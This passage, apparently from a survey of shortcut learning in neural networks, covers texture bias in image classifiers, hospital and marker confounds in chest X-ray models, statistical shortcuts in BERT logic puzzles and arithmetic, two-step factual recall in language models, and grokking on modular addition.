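| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The averaging also makes a BagNet's heatmaps exact, since each patch's contribution is a term in a sum. The patches with the most evidence for "tench", a large freshwater fish, often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up to be photographed. The networks recognised book jackets mainly by their text, and confused the jackets with printed T-shirts and websites.

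Brendel and Bethge also looked for similarities between BagNets and ordinary CNNs, since a BagNet's success does not prove that ordinary CNNs classify images the same way. They scrambled pictures with a method that keeps the local patterns but destroys their arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. They also covered several parts of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect if the parts are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less so of deeper and more accurate networks, which must therefore combine information over longer distances.

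### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion that Geirhos and colleagues drew from the cue-conflict pictures. They point out that the texture in those pictures included colours and fragments of outline, and covered the background as well as the object, so the pictures contained more texture than shape. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

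They object more generally that putting two cues in conflict shows which one a network follows, not how much it depends on either. A network might recognise 90% of animals from shape alone and 90% from texture alone, yet follow texture in every cue-conflict picture. Removing all texture would reduce its accuracy only slightly. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

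They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To remove shape, they cut a picture into square tiles and shuffled them. A grid of 3 by 3 tiles breaks up the overall outline, and a grid of 6 by 6 also breaks up the shapes of parts, such as an ear or a wheel. To remove texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the picture to shades of grey. Twenty people took the same test, with written category names in place of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

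| | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT, an image transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from shuffling small tiles than from smoothing, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape and has no inherent bias towards texture. But the losses are hard to compare because the alterations were not equally strong. By the paper's measurements, at nearly the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling small tiles left only about 18% of the shape. The basic ResNet-50 also lost a fifth of its accuracy from smoothing, while people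 lost only 2%, so the network did depend on texture more than people did. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no alteration removes a cue completely, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the tiles, which could themselves mislead a network.

The two papers disagree less about the networks than their titles suggest. Both sets of results fit a basic CNN that depends heavily on small local patterns and much less on the overall outline. Geirhos and colleagues call such patterns texture, and by their definition even a picture filled with bottles has a "bottle texture". Burgert and colleagues count the outline of a small part as shape. Much of the evidence BagNets used came from patches on the edges of objects, which could be called either texture or shape.

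They also agree that the preference is not built into CNNs. In the earlier experiments, training on stylised pictures changed it. In the later ones, a modern training procedure with more varied image distortions more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 retained when small tiles were shuffled, though some of that gain may come from training distortions that resemble the test. CLIP, a vision-language model that learned to match pictures with their captions, came closest to people on every alteration except the removal of colour, where the CNN EfficientNet was slightly closer. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions direct a network towards the meaning of a picture, but the comparison does not separate the effect of captions from that of CLIP's other differences, such as its training pictures.

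Whether relying on a local pattern counts as a shortcut depends on the pattern. Elephants do have elephant skin, so identifying them by it is a heuristic based on fact, and it fails mainly on pictures that researchers construct. Using fingers to identify a tench is a shortcut, because the connection depends on how people photograph the fish and fails when the fish is in water. Shape isn't always the better cue. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on aerial and satellite images, the networks relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, which makes sense for categories such as fields and residential areas. On medical images they relied more on colour, which doctors also use when they examine skin or stained tissue.

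### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Shortcuts matter more in medical imaging, where a classifier can appear to detect a disease when it is actually detecting where the image was made. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on new X-rays from both places and from a hospital network in Indiana. The study used 158,323 X-rays in total.

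They measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A CNN trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test set and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Tested on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined figure was much higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Over 90% of the combined pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray therefore reaches an AUC of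 0.861.

CNNs could easily learn such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Its heatmaps highlighted the corners of the picture and the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But the token was not essential. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Scanners and image processing seem to leave traces across the whole picture.

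To test whether the pneumonia classifiers exploited this, the researchers assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only its division between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
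| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The classifier appeared more accurate at the two training hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but it did not improve at Indiana. Its performance there appeared to decline, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figures are imprecise and the decline may partly be chance. The improvement at the training hospitals is much more certain.

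Training and using a classifier at a single hospital would not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a CNN could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A shortcut can also work at every hospital and still be useless for diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a classifier may learn to detect the tube. It would then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

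### COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020 several groups reported CNNs that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, so the groups had generally taken all their positive examples from one source and all the negative ones from another. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) calls this "worst-case confounding". Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis perfectly, so a network can succeed by recognising the source.

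DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach. They combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They also built a second collection, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts because its positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain. The CNNs they trained on each collection had average AUCs above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same collection, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on X-rays from the other. The gap remained when they used simpler networks, and when they restricted the positive label in the Spanish data to patients whose X-rays showed visible signs of the disease.

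Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the left-or-right markers, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues checked two of these cues by editing X-rays. They swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the negative X-ray, the new marker raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one half. Only 4 of the 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. In the positive X-ray, the swap lowered the estimate but left it close to 99%, so the marker was not the only evidence the network used.

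Patients' shoulders also tended to appear higher in the positive X-rays. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top of the image increased the model's predicted odds of a positive result several hundredfold, though the predicted probability stayed below 1%. These edits involved only a few X-rays, so they show that the cues can affect predictions, but not how much of the overall accuracy depends on them.

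The researchers also trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The networks changed the markers and borders, but they also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease. The classifiers probably used both kinds of feature. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the classifiers' performance.

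Even the AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 may overstate how well the classifiers detected signs of the disease. A CNN can identify a patient's sex and whether the X-rays passed through the chest from the front or the back, even in images from hospitals outside its training data. If men were more likely to test positive in both collections, a classifier could gain accuracy in both by identifying men. A test at a new hospital therefore exposes only the shortcuts that fail there. According to the Allen School, doctors rarely if ever relied on these classifiers, because laboratory tests for COVID-19 were available.

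### Diet from knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily such results arise by training CNNs on a task that should be impossible, predicting from knee X-rays whether a person avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study of knee disease. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), a paper on the language people use about AI, describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate.

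Knees presumably don't show whether a person eats beans, but an X-ray contains other information about the person and the clinic. The study collected its images at several centres, whose patients differed, and a network can recognise the centre from the image. If people at one centre eat more beans, recognising the centre is enough to do better than chance. Healthcare in Europe, a trade publication, quotes Hill as saying that the algorithm could even learn the year in which an X-ray was taken. Such clues are the only plausible explanation for any success at predicting bean consumption, whereas a pneumonia classifier might combine them with real signs of disease.

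### Later medical classifiers

Better data can remove particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each test whether one property, such as sharpness or contrast, distinguishes the positive from the negative X-rays in a dataset. Both properties distinguished them in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, had supplied the positive X-rays for the Spanish collection of DeGrave and colleagues, while the negative X-rays came from a different archive. Combining two sources can therefore create a shortcut that is absent from each.

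*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcut learning affects many diseases and types of network, and that more data doesn't always reduce it, though more accurately labelled and less biased data can. The paper presents software that searches large collections of chest X-rays for problems before anyone trains a network on them.

A classifier can also lose accuracy on new patients from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from one institution, collected over partly different periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, the source of its training data, and 0.67 on the second. A shortcut could explain this decline, but so could changes in the patients or the disease, and the two figures alone are not enough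 to tell which.

Many newer medical systems build on foundation models, large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents software for detecting shortcuts in such networks, warns that a shortcut in a foundation model can spread to every system built on it. It also notes that the internal activations of medical imaging networks can reveal a patient's demographic characteristics. This does not prove that the networks use those characteristics for diagnosis.

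### Limits of heatmaps

Heatmaps helped uncover the source tag, the blue bands and the hospital markers, but they are weak evidence of how a classifier reaches its answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that a complete explanation would trace the whole causal chain from input to output, and that no method yet provides one. A heatmap shows which pixels were important, but not what the network computed from them. If it highlights the lungs, the network may have detected an infection, or only the contrast setting of the scanner. Even a BagNet's exact heatmaps do not explain how the network turned a patch into evidence for "tench", and Brendel and Bethge had to look at many patches to notice the fingers.

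The resulting map also depends on the method. Relevance propagation divides the network's score among the pixels. Sensitivity analysis, another common method, measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied both to a network that played the video game Breakout, in which a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks. Relevance propagation assigned more and more relevance to the tunnel as training progressed, but sensitivity analysis assigned it none. Both maps can be correct because the methods measure different things, but someone who saw only one could misjudge the network's strategy.

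Heatmaps can also mislead when a network has several sources of the same information. The metal token stood out in the X-rays of Zech and colleagues, but most other regions also revealed which hospital the X-ray came from, so covering the token would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues themselves call heatmaps inexact. A classifier may also appear sound on a handful of X-rays and reveal its shortcut only across many. A network will produce a heatmap for any prediction, however absurd. The knee classifiers of Hill and colleagues came with heatmaps, although no part of a knee shows whether a patient eats beans.

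Researchers can therefore use a heatmap to form hypotheses and test them by editing the image, as with the source tag and the X-ray markers. *RoentMod* (2026) presents a model that alters chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts. Such edits need controls, like the 1,000 random patches in the COVID-19 experiment. A controlled edit can show that a marker changes the diagnosis, but not how the network gets from the marker to its answer.

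## Logical deduction: answers predicted from problem statistics

The clues that BERT learned in natural-language inference came from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences, and the clues in the X-rays came from the hospitals that took them. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that BERT also learned shortcuts from logic puzzles, even though a computer had generated the puzzles at random.

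### SimpleLogic puzzles

Each puzzle in the SimpleLogic collection gives some facts about a person called Alice and some if-then rules, and the solver must decide whether a further statement about her is true. A puzzle uses between 5 and 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules. The rules are random, so knowing what the adjectives mean does not help.

In one of the puzzles, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, there are more than 60 rules, and the question is whether she is dull. Three of the rules are enough to answer it:

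- If lonely, then tame.
- If tame, then friendly.
- If friendly, then dull.

The answer is therefore "true", and the puzzle has a depth of 3 because the proof takes three steps. A rule can have up to three conditions and applies only if all of them hold. The same puzzle contains the rule "If tender and plain and lonely, then elegant", which never applies because nothing in the puzzle makes Alice plain. A statement that doesn't follow from the facts and rules counts as false.

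A procedure called forward chaining solves every such puzzle. It applies all the rules whose conditions hold, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until it reaches the statement in question or finds nothing new.

### A version of BERT that solves every puzzle

BERT might fail at these puzzles simply because its architecture cannot carry out forward chaining. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out by working out a set of weights by hand. In their version of BERT, the first layer converts the text into a list of rules and gives every condition and conclusion a truth value, which is 1 if it is proved and 0 if not. Rules with fewer than three conditions get extra ones that are always true. Each later layer then performs one round of forward chaining:

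1. Three attention heads, one for each condition of a rule, find conclusions elsewhere with the same adjective and copy their truth values.
2. The MLP layer adds up the three values and marks the rule's own conclusion as proved if all three conditions hold.

The copying is slightly inexact. A proved condition arrives as a number between 0.8 and 1, and an unproved one as a number between 0 and 0.2. Three proved conditions therefore add up to at least 2.4, while two proved and one unproved add up to at most 2.2. For a sum s, the MLP layer computes

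truth value of the conclusion = 10 × [max(0, s – 2.3) – max(0, s – 2.4)]

which is 1 if s is 2.4 or more and 0 if s is 2.3 or less. With n layers, the network can solve any puzzle that takes up to n – 2 steps. BERT has 12 layers, so it can manage 10 steps, and SimpleLogic never requires more than 6. The researchers built this network and it made no errors. Suitable weights therefore exist, though the proof does not say whether training would ever find them.

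### Two samples of the same puzzles

Zhang and colleagues generated training puzzles in two ways. The rule-priority method picks facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. The label-priority method first decides which adjectives are true of Alice, and then picks random facts and rules that agree with that decision. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle, but they produce particular puzzles with different frequencies. The researchers generated 560,000 puzzles with each method, spread evenly over depths 0 to 6, and trained a separate copy of BERT on each sample:

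| Training sample | Test sample | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Each copy did very well on the sample it was trained on and much worse on the other. This is unusually clear evidence of a shortcut, because both samples had the same vocabulary, sentence patterns and range of sizes, and forward chaining would have worked equally well on both. The copy trained on rule-priority puzzles still handled short proofs in both samples, so some of what it learned applied beyond its own sample.

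Training on both samples together did not solve the problem. BERT then scored 95.6% on the deepest puzzles in the mixture but only 55.2% on those from a slightly altered label-priority method, whose puzzles tended to allow more alternative proofs.

### How the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a puzzle can make more statements provable but never fewer. Puzzles with many rules are therefore more likely to have the answer "true". In the rule-priority sample, the answer was "true" for about half of the puzzles with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. A network can use the number of rules to predict the answer without applying any of them. Rule length is also a clue, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

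An invented sample of 360 puzzles shows why removing one clue leaves the other. Suppose that a researcher balances the sample by deleting, at random, half of the false puzzles with few rules and half of the true puzzles with many:

| Puzzles | True / false before | True / false after |
|---|---|---|
| Few rules, mostly short | 50 / 40 | 50 / 20 |
| Few rules, mostly long | 10 / 80 | 10 / 40 |
| Many rules, mostly short | 80 / 10 | 40 / 10 |
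| Many rules, mostly long | 40 / 50 | 20 / 50 |

Before the deletion, answering "true" whenever there are many rules is right for 240 of the 360 puzzles, or 67%. Afterwards, it is right for 120 of 240, which is no better than guessing. But answering "true" whenever the rules are short is now right for 180 of 240, or 75%, up slightly from 72% before the deletion.

Zhang and colleagues similarly balanced the number of rules in their real data. On the deepest puzzles, BERT trained on the original rule-priority sample scored 95.5% on that sample but 88.3% on the balanced one, so it had been using the number of rules. Training on the balanced sample raised its score on the deepest label-priority puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to other statistical clues, which is plausible, but they did not identify which ones BERT used.

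Balancing several clues at once quickly becomes expensive. If a share p of the puzzles with some combination of properties are true, and p is more than half, then a balanced set of a given size requires generating k times as many puzzles, where

k = 1 / [2 × (1 – p)]

Among rule-priority puzzles with 15 facts, about 91% were true, so k is about 5.5. Among those that also had a particular average rule length, 97.5% were true, so k is 20. When the number of rules was also fixed, 99.1% were true, so k is about 56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could find and remove every such clue.

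### Single proof steps and newer models

A different training task can make these clues useless. In *Reasoning in Transformers*, Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the BERT experiment with similar results, then trained BART, a transformer of similar size that can write text. One version of BART wrote out a whole proof before its answer, but it still learned shortcuts. After training on label-priority puzzles, it scored 94% on puzzles of that type and 81% on rule-priority puzzles.

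Another version of BART only chose the next rule to apply. An ordinary program applied the rule, added the new fact to the puzzle and returned the updated puzzle to the network for the next step. This system scored above 99.8% on every sample, whichever one it had trained on. The number of rules may help a network guess the final answer, but it does not indicate which rule to apply next. However, the program kept track of what had been proved, so this network had less to do than BERT.

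Some newer language models solve such puzzles without special training. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, M. Roy and colleagues (2025) generated new puzzles with depths of up to 11, and a second set in which random strings of characters replaced the adjectives. GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored 100% on both sets. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with ordinary words and about 65% with random strings. It may have relied on familiar words, although random strings are also harder to read and copy. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored about 65% on both sets.

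### Sums in fixed and varied order

GPT-5's result does not settle whether a transformer can work through several steps internally, without writing them down. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, studied this with arithmetic, training a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as:

a = 6 + 2, b = a – 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?

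The network had to give the answer, 9, immediately. Numbers started again from 0 after 22, so 20 + 5 gave 2. The training problems had up to five steps. To stop the network from using memorised intermediate results, the researchers excluded test problems that began with the same steps as a training problem, apart from the first step.

In the first experiment, the equations always came in the order needed to solve them. The network scored 100% on problems of up to five steps, 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven, although it had never trained on problems that long.

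Activation patching suggested that the network solved the problems one step at a time. When the researchers changed the first number, the activations that affected the answer lay mainly at the end of each equation, and in deeper layers for later equations. This would happen if the network finished each step and passed its result to the next.

They then tested what those activations contained. In the problem a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, the value of d is 15. Changing the first two equations to a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10 leaves d at 15, while changing them to a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 4 makes it 9. Activations patched in from after the second equation had little effect when d was still 15 and a larger effect when d had changed. So at that point the network was carrying the value of d, regardless of which numbers had produced it.

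A further test limited how many previous tokens the attention heads could attend to. When they could attend to only the last six, the length of one equation, the network could no longer solve the problems. Its accuracy recovered quickly once they could also attend to part of the previous equation. The network was computing real intermediate steps, but the fixed order of the equations made them easier. The variable in each equation was always the result of the previous one, so the network never had to find a variable by its name.

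In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues shuffled the equations in the training data. Accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%, and it depended heavily on how many equations subtracted a variable, as in b = 3 – a. These are the results for five-step problems with the equations in their original order:

| Variables subtracted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

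Guessing would give about 4%. Lin and colleagues attribute the result to the network skipping the variables and combining the numbers directly. For the problem with a = 6 + 2, it could compute 6 + 2 – 3 + 4 regardless of the order of the equations. But if the second equation is b = 3 – a, the correct calculation is 3 – 6 – 2 + 4. The signs of the 6 and the 2 now depend on an equation they don't appear in, so combining the numbers as written gives the wrong answer.

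A network of this size can learn to subtract variables, since subtracting them barely affected the network trained in fixed order. Patching also supports the explanation. In three-step problems, patching at the variable's position had no effect on the answer when the equation was a + 3, 3 + a or a – 3, but it did when the equation was 3 – a. This test used a larger, pretrained GPT-2 because the small network was too inaccurate. With much more training data, the larger network reached about 45% accuracy on five-step problems in which all four variables were subtracted. That is roughly ten times the rate expected from guessing, so it must have learned more than combining the numbers directly.

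The rule also differs from the shortcut of counting the rules in a logic puzzle, and is better described as a heuristic that the network failed to replace. A quarter of the equations after the first subtracted a variable, in both the training and test data, so direct combination works for only about a third of five-step problems.

Lin and colleagues then gave three-step problems to four large language models, which had to answer without writing any steps. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two, while the order of the equations mattered much less. GPT-4o even did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. These results fit the same heuristic, but the researchers did not examine these models' internals, so their paper's title overstates their findings.

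### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Models can take another shortcut on questions about real facts, because they may have stored a direct link between the question and the answer. A model could complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It could also link Dallas directly to Austin, because the two names often occur in the same texts. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes an experiment in which accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three when such direct links no longer helped.

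Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes the sentence about Dallas. They used an attribution graph, an approximate map of how a model's features influence each other and the answer. It contained two routes to "Austin":

- **Two steps:** features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features that favour naming a capital, and together they raised the score of "Austin".
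- **Shortcut:** features for Dallas also directly activated features that favour the word "Austin".

Because the graph is only an approximation, the researchers tested it by changing activations in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

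They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability, although the sentence it was given still mentioned Dallas. Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople".

A stored link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain these answers. Damaging that link might stop the model from answering "Austin", but it would not make the model name the capital of whichever state the researchers had inserted. A later part of the model must have used the state to find the capital, and it worked the same way for several places, as one would expect of an internal variable for "the place whose capital is wanted". In the original sentence, the model stopped naming capitals when the researchers suppressed the features for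 capitals, so the name of the state was not enough by itself. This counts against the objection that the California features simply favour any word connected with California.

The swap does not show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to suppress one state and activate another, and they had to intervene more strongly for places outside the United States. Both routes lead to "Austin", so the correct answer does not show which one mattered more. The model might rely mostly on the shortcut for famous pairs of cities and on the two steps for others. A single sentence also cannot show how often the model takes intermediate steps. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists, but not necessarily that it is common.

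Later work found the same intermediate step in other models. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on 100 questions about capitals. Their automated method found features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing these features lowered the probability of the right answer, and strengthening them raised it. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that replacing Texas with California also produces "Sacramento" in the newer Gemma-3-4B. These results make it unlikely that the result for the Dallas sentence was a fluke, but they all concern capitals, which are among the most common facts in a model's training text.

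Researchers can rule out stored links by testing models on invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking questions that required combining two facts. When the models answered without writing out steps, they failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

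Another option is to write questions that combine real facts rarely found together. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results for such questions in January 2026. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions, compared with 31% and 7% for the older Claude Opus 4.

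## Modular addition: small networks that learned a general rule

Lin and colleagues gave their networks problems in arithmetic modulo 23. Adding modulo n means adding normally and keeping the remainder after division by n. Clocks use n = 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 10 + 5 = 15 and 15 – 12 = 3. Researchers who examined the internals of small networks trained only on modular addition found a general procedure, in contrast to the networks that relied on shortcuts.

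### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation, such as addition or division modulo 97, and tested whether they could predict the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

On division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data, a network answered almost every training question correctly within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps and came close to 100% only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues call this late jump "grokking". The delay was typical when the training data was barely sufficient. With more data, accuracy on seen and unseen questions rose closer together. Weight decay, a standard technique that steadily shrinks a network's weights towards zero during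 training, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other training variants. Networks never generalised on some tables. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised their training data, even when it covered 95% of the table.

Researchers can test every possible question in these tasks, which they can't do with photographs or X-rays. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) notes that the test questions contain only new combinations of familiar elements, so stored answers don't help. For the same reason, the rule covers only a finite set, and a network trained on 97 symbols has no way to handle a 98th.

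### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) it answered nearly 100% of the others correctly. They then worked out from its weights how it calculated the answers.

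The network places the numbers on circles. On a clock face, the number t lies at an angle of 30° × t. More generally, a circle of frequency k places t at the angle

wt, where w = k × 360° / n

With k = 1, the numbers go round the circle once in order. With k = 5 and n = 12, each step from one number to the next covers 150°. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the point.

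Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which two trigonometric identities make possible:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) – sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On the clock face, 10 and 5 sit at 300° and 150°. Their cosines are 0.5 and –0.87, and their sines are –0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives the cosine of the sum as –0.43 + 0.43 = 0, and the second gives its sine as 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. These values correspond to 90°, the position of 3. Because 450° and 90° are the same direction, no separate step is needed to subtract 12.

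To turn this point into an answer, the network gives every candidate c a score:

cos(w(a + b – c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. But 2 and 4 are close to 3 on the clock face and score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. The network solves this by adding up the scores from several frequencies. For 10 + 5, a second circle with k = 5 has this effect:

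| Candidate | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | –0.87 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | –0.87 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | –0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The trained network relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Modulo 113, 80 + 50 is 17. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer, 17, which scores 1. Summed over all five frequencies with equal weights, 25 scores about 1.4 and 17 scores 5.

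A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits, and 433 of its 512 neurons mostly followed a single frequency. Ablations supported the account, since removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Unlike the memorising networks, this network therefore has an internal quantity (the angle of the sum) that it computes and uses in the same way for every pair.

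### From memorised answers to a general circuit

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to track the network's use of them earlier in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its logits keep only the five frequencies, so it falls as the general circuit forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so removing five barely affects them. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memorisation and rises as it switches to the general circuit.

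| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | low |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | begins to fall | rises | low |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | jumps to nearly 100% |

The general circuit formed gradually, thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped, but the memorised answers interfered with it on unseen pairs until the cleanup. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay. In their account, the general circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so training removes the memorised answers once the general circuit works. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks did not grok. Barez and colleagues report that the idea of two competing circuits also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that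 has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on much less data. Bhaskar and colleagues found that in BERT, by contrast, the better solution built on the shortcut's attention heads instead of replacing them.

Both measures can be computed only after training, because they require the finished network's frequencies. Explaining why training produces circles is a separate problem. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the neuron's random starting values determine which one dominates. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such analyses assume frequencies are the right way to describe the weights, and instead tries to derive the circles from statistics of the training data.

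### The Clock and the Pizza

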